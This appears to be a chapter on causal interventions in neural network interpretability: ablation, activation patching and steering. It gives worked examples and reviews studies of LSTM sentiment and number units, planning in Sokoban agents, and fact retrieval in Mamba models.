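A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network relies on it, researchers change the network's state as it runs and see whether the prediction changes. *Ablation* removes part of the state, usually by fixing a unit at zero or at its average value, as Hintze and colleagues did with their relay units and Torre and colleagues with their kick neurons. *State replacement*, or activation patching, copies part of the state from a run on one input into a run on another. *Steering* pushes the output in a chosen direction by adding a vector to the state or holding a unit at a set value.

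In the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with inputs 4, 0, 0 and 1, setting $h_2$ to 0 lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1. The difference of 0.5 is the first input's contribution, because nothing else has entered the state by step 2. We can also replace $h_2$ with its value from another run. With inputs 8, 0, 0 and 1, $h_2$ is 4, and copying that value into the original run changes the prediction to 2, the same as in the second run. The state is all that passes from one step to the next, so replacing all of it always reproduces the other run from that step on, as long as the later inputs match. Replacement becomes informative when it covers only a few units, one layer or one direction.

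Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, use a measure that puts such effects on a common scale. They run a language model on "Michael Jordan professionally played", then on the same words with Pelé as the subject. In a third run, they use the Pelé prompt but copy in one state from the Jordan run. If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the indirect effect of that state is

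$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

For example, if the probability is 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5, so the copied state restores half of the difference between the first two.

### Unfamiliar states and spare copies

An intervention can mislead by putting the network in a state it never normally reaches. The saturated network $h_t = \tanh(3\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ stores a sign by staying near 0.995 or −0.995. If a researcher sets the state to 0, the next small input decides which of the two values it moves to, so the result depends on that input and not on what the ablation removed. Using the unit's average doesn't help if both values are equally common, because the average is then also 0. Copying −0.995 from another run avoids the problem. Sharma and colleagues swap the subject's name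 because the older method, adding random noise to the subject's word vectors, can produce states unlike any from real text. Replacement reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since one unit from the Jordan run and all the others from the Pelé run may be a combination that no sentence produces.

The other problem is that a different unit may hold a copy of the same information. Removing either unit alone then barely changes the prediction, so a researcher who ablated the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Occlusion failed in the same way with $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$.

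### The sentiment unit

A well-known unit in a recurrent language model shows how much copies matter. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned only to predict the next byte, usually one character in English text, and received no sentiment labels. Even so, one unit took clearly different values after positive and negative film reviews. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers took this small difference to mean that the one unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

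But the difference would also be small if the other units held the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers with and without the sentiment unit. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
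|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on the Treebank accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment unit. Other units in the state therefore also carry plenty of information about sentiment.

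Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs after the LSTM had read the whole review with the unit in place, so their result doesn't show that the language model can do without it. The other units may have received their information about sentiment from this unit at earlier steps, through the recurrent weights. Fixing the unit at zero while the LSTM reads would show whether the other units still carry that information without it.

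Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews, though their aim was to steer the text. With the unit at 1, one sample began "Best hammock ever!", and with it at −1, another called its purchase "A waste of time and money". So the unit affects what the model writes. However, they published only a handful of samples, and some of the negative ones contain praise, such as "Great little item". Counting positive and negative reviews would give a better measure of the effect's size, especially if compared with counts for other units held at the same values.

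The name "sentiment unit" may also be too broad. Radford and colleagues describe the unit's value as a running estimate of local sentiment, and Donnelly and Roegiest's experiments with the full state suggest that recent words matter a great deal. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank text lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.8% to 52.2%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one added word made little difference, but ten added words lowered accuracy to 50.3%. A classifier that used the state averaged over the whole text was hardly affected.

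### Two units that carry number to the verb

Researchers have traced the units involved in subject-verb agreement and removed them from the running network. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed, which has two layers of 650 units each. The model gets a sentence right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

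Lakretz and colleagues fixed each of the model's 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and tested the model on sentences built from templates. Two units in the upper layer stood out. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced the model's accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular.

| Example | Unit removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
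|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 776 | 99.3 | 79.2 |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7 | 82.0 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 776 | 93.9 | 75.3 |

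As with the relay units, the damage was selective, so zero is unlikely to be simply a harmful value for these units. The researchers also replicated the key findings in models with other random starting weights and settings.

The gates show how the units work. In "The boy near the cars greets", unit 988 goes through these steps:

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the old cell state, while the input gate opens and lets the new value in.
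2. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the plural "cars" can't overwrite the stored value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and passes the value to the readout.

This unit's readout weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs. Both units store their own grammatical number as a negative value. The real gates differ from this scheme in one way. The input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun carries the number.

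To find out what controls these gates, the researchers looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a linear model to predict, at each word, how many grammatical phrases were still open, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, became active at the subject, stayed active until the verb and then dropped sharply, even when another verb came in between. It has strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates. While active, it therefore helps preserve the stored number and block input from new nouns.

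The evidence for this last part is less direct. Removing the syntax units as a group hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size, though in one condition the difference fell just short of significance. The specific role of unit 1150 is inferred from its activity and weights. One could test that role directly by switching the unit off between subject and verb and watching the gates of units 776 and 988.

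### Where the copies of number are

Removing one number unit hardly affected the network's accuracy on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because other units also hold the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to read this number at the subject, using every unit except 776 and 988. The probe worked for a few words, but after an intervening noun of the opposite number it was wrong almost every time, because these short-range units had switched to the number of the latest noun. The researchers identified ten short-range units, and removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the simple sentences.

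So the copies work over short distances but fail over longer ones, which is why ablating single units revealed units 776 and 988 only in the harder sentences. The two kinds of unit may also explain why Giulianelli and colleagues' probes detected one representation of number at the subject and another between the subject and the verb.

The copies can also override the stored value. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that units 776 and 988 nearly always stored the correct number, even in sentences where the model chose the wrong verb form. The researchers suggest that the short-range units interfere. A plot of unit 988 would then show the correct number without revealing the mistake.

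### Correcting a state in the middle of a sentence

Giulianelli and colleagues had found that in sentences the model later got wrong, number was already poorly stored at the subject. They used their probes to correct the stored number. After the subject, they paused the LSTM and used the probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then calculated the gradient of each probe's error with respect to the state, moved the hidden and cell states of both layers a small step in the direction that reduced the error, and let the LSTM continue processing the sentence.

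In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the edit, the score of "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while that of "suggests" hardly changed, so the correct form now scored higher. The scores of the words in between stayed almost the same. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones.

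The gain on natural sentences amounts to only three more correct answers out of 41. The gain on nonsense sentences, 18 more out of 369, is better evidence. The experiment shows how to test a probe but not how to build a better language model, because the correction used the right answer, which isn't available when the model is predicting real text.

The intervention supports the probes. If they had relied on patterns that the LSTM ignores, moving the state along those patterns should not have changed the verb. The correction also lasted and spread, with probes on later states and on unedited gates becoming more accurate. Pushing the states towards the wrong grammatical number would be a useful companion experiment, since accuracy should then fall.

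### Drawing a plan on the board

Besides single bits such as a verb's number, researchers have also decoded and changed whole sequences of future moves in recurrent networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The network is an LSTM with three layers. Its layout suits visualization because each layer's state contains 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and researchers call each of these steps a tick. The network learned to play from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game.

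Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either prediction can be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers in the network's state at that square and had just 160 weights. It did far better than a probe that was given the same square of the actual board, so the state at a square must contain information from elsewhere on the board.

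The researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board and redrew them after each tick. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the first route was short but blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

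To test whether the network used what the arrows showed, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and a vector for the direction the agent needed to go at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in percent.

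| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe vectors, random vectors | Route of a box: probe vectors, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6, 33.7 | 56.2, 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1, 29.8 | 72.7, 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8, 27.8 | 80.6, 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's own route, and their results varied widely. In layer 3, they succeeded on an average of 27.8% of levels, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points over five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have succeeded on more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. The layer 3 results for boxes are more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked for them. The agent also had to find most of the long route itself, since the researchers marked only its beginning. In the examples they published, the decoded arrows also changed to the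 new route.

### From arrows to the channels behind them

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan is visible without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels of a separately trained network of the same design. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, taken over the whole board. In 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction.

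Their ablation avoids unfamiliar states by setting only a channel's previous value to zero, rather than fixing the channel itself at zero. The network then recomputes the channel from the current board and the other channels, so the channel has a fairly normal value but can't carry a plan from one step to the next. Ablating all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

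Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to change the agent's next move, and compared this with edits along probe directions. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and editing along the box probe in 82.5%. For the agent's movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This fits the agent probe, but it is too strong for the box probe, which did nearly as well as the channels. Editing channels that hold only the agent's next move succeeded in up to 99.7% of cases. This confirms the labels of those channels but is weak evidence about planning, because they feed the output almost directly.

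Once the researchers knew the channels, they could read the algorithm from the weights. Some weights extend a route by one square in the channel's direction, and others let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When a box has two possible routes, their channels suppress each other until only one route stays active. When the researchers deleted the weights between the two channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

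### What the Sokoban experiments prove about planning

Whether the agent plans depends on the definition of planning. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The probes and path channels together establish that the agent forms plans. The interventions establish that it acts on them, since changing the decoded route changed its moves.

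The least certain claim is that the network evaluates routes. Bush and colleagues inferred this from levels where the network replaced a poor route with a better one. The negative values at obstacles give the network a way to reject impossible routes, but it doesn't appear to compare possible routes by how much reward each would lose. Each move slightly reduces the agent's reward, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They still describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That description fits if growing several routes until one connects counts as optimization, but not if optimization requires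 the agent to estimate what each route is worth.

The experiments also don't show that recurrent networks plan in general. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a simplified Pac-Man game, but say it remains open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment. Planning is unusually easy to study in Sokoban because each square of the board has its own place in the network's state. A researcher therefore knows where to look for a plan and how to draw it, whereas a language model's state has no such map.

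### Where a fact reaches the last word

In a language model, one can test where information travels between words. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to move information about the subject, Beats Music, to the last token, "by", where it predicts the answer. Sharma and colleagues looked for this route in Mamba-2.8b by copying the residual-stream vector of one token at a time between runs on 400 facts. In the early and middle layers, copying mattered most at the last token of the subject. After layer 46, it mattered at the last token of the prompt, where the indirect effect rose to 1. Where this change happens is more informative than the value of 1, which is expected because this one vector almost determines the prediction so late in the network.

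Mamba and transformers share this pattern of an early and a late site, but different components produce it in each. In a transformer, the feedforward part of each layer has its effect at the subject and not at the last token. Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba that works only at the subject.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut connections between tokens instead. They took the coefficients behind Ali and colleagues' attention-like maps and zeroed those linking the subject to the last token. In the one-unit network, cutting the connection from the first input to the last output lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1, just as setting $h_2$ to 0 did. Unlike setting $h_2$ to 0, the cut doesn't change the outputs at steps 2 and 3.

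The researchers made each cut in nine consecutive layers and moved this window through the network. They used 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Cutting the subject off from the last token lowered this probability most in the later middle layers. The result held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2, and for Mamba models of several sizes. The agreement with Sharma and colleagues' results is good evidence that the subject's information reaches the last token at about this depth. The window limits how precisely the experiment can locate this transfer, especially in the smallest models, where nine layers are 37.5% of the network.

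Other connections differed between the architectures. GPT-2 depended on the words for the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, and the Mamba models did so in later ones. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token, whatever it was, while the Mamba models did not. Two newer transformers, Llama 3 and Mistral, showed the same pattern as GPT-2.

A cut blocks only the direct connection. Information about the subject can still reach the last token through a word in between, so a cut that has no effect doesn't prove that the information stayed where it was.

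Endy and colleagues also cut connections for only some of the features within each layer. Cutting the third that forget most slowly had nearly the same effect as cutting them all, while cutting the third that forget fastest had almost no effect. Part of this difference follows from how the features were grouped, because a feature that forgets quickly has lost most of what it held about the subject by the last token.

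Cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained. One possibility is that the connection carries information against the right answer for every fact. A simpler one is that the cut puts the model in an unfamiliar state, where it becomes overconfident in whichever answer it already ranked first. That answer was always the right one, because the test included only facts that the model completed correctly. Repeating the cut on facts that the model gets wrong would distinguish the two explanations.
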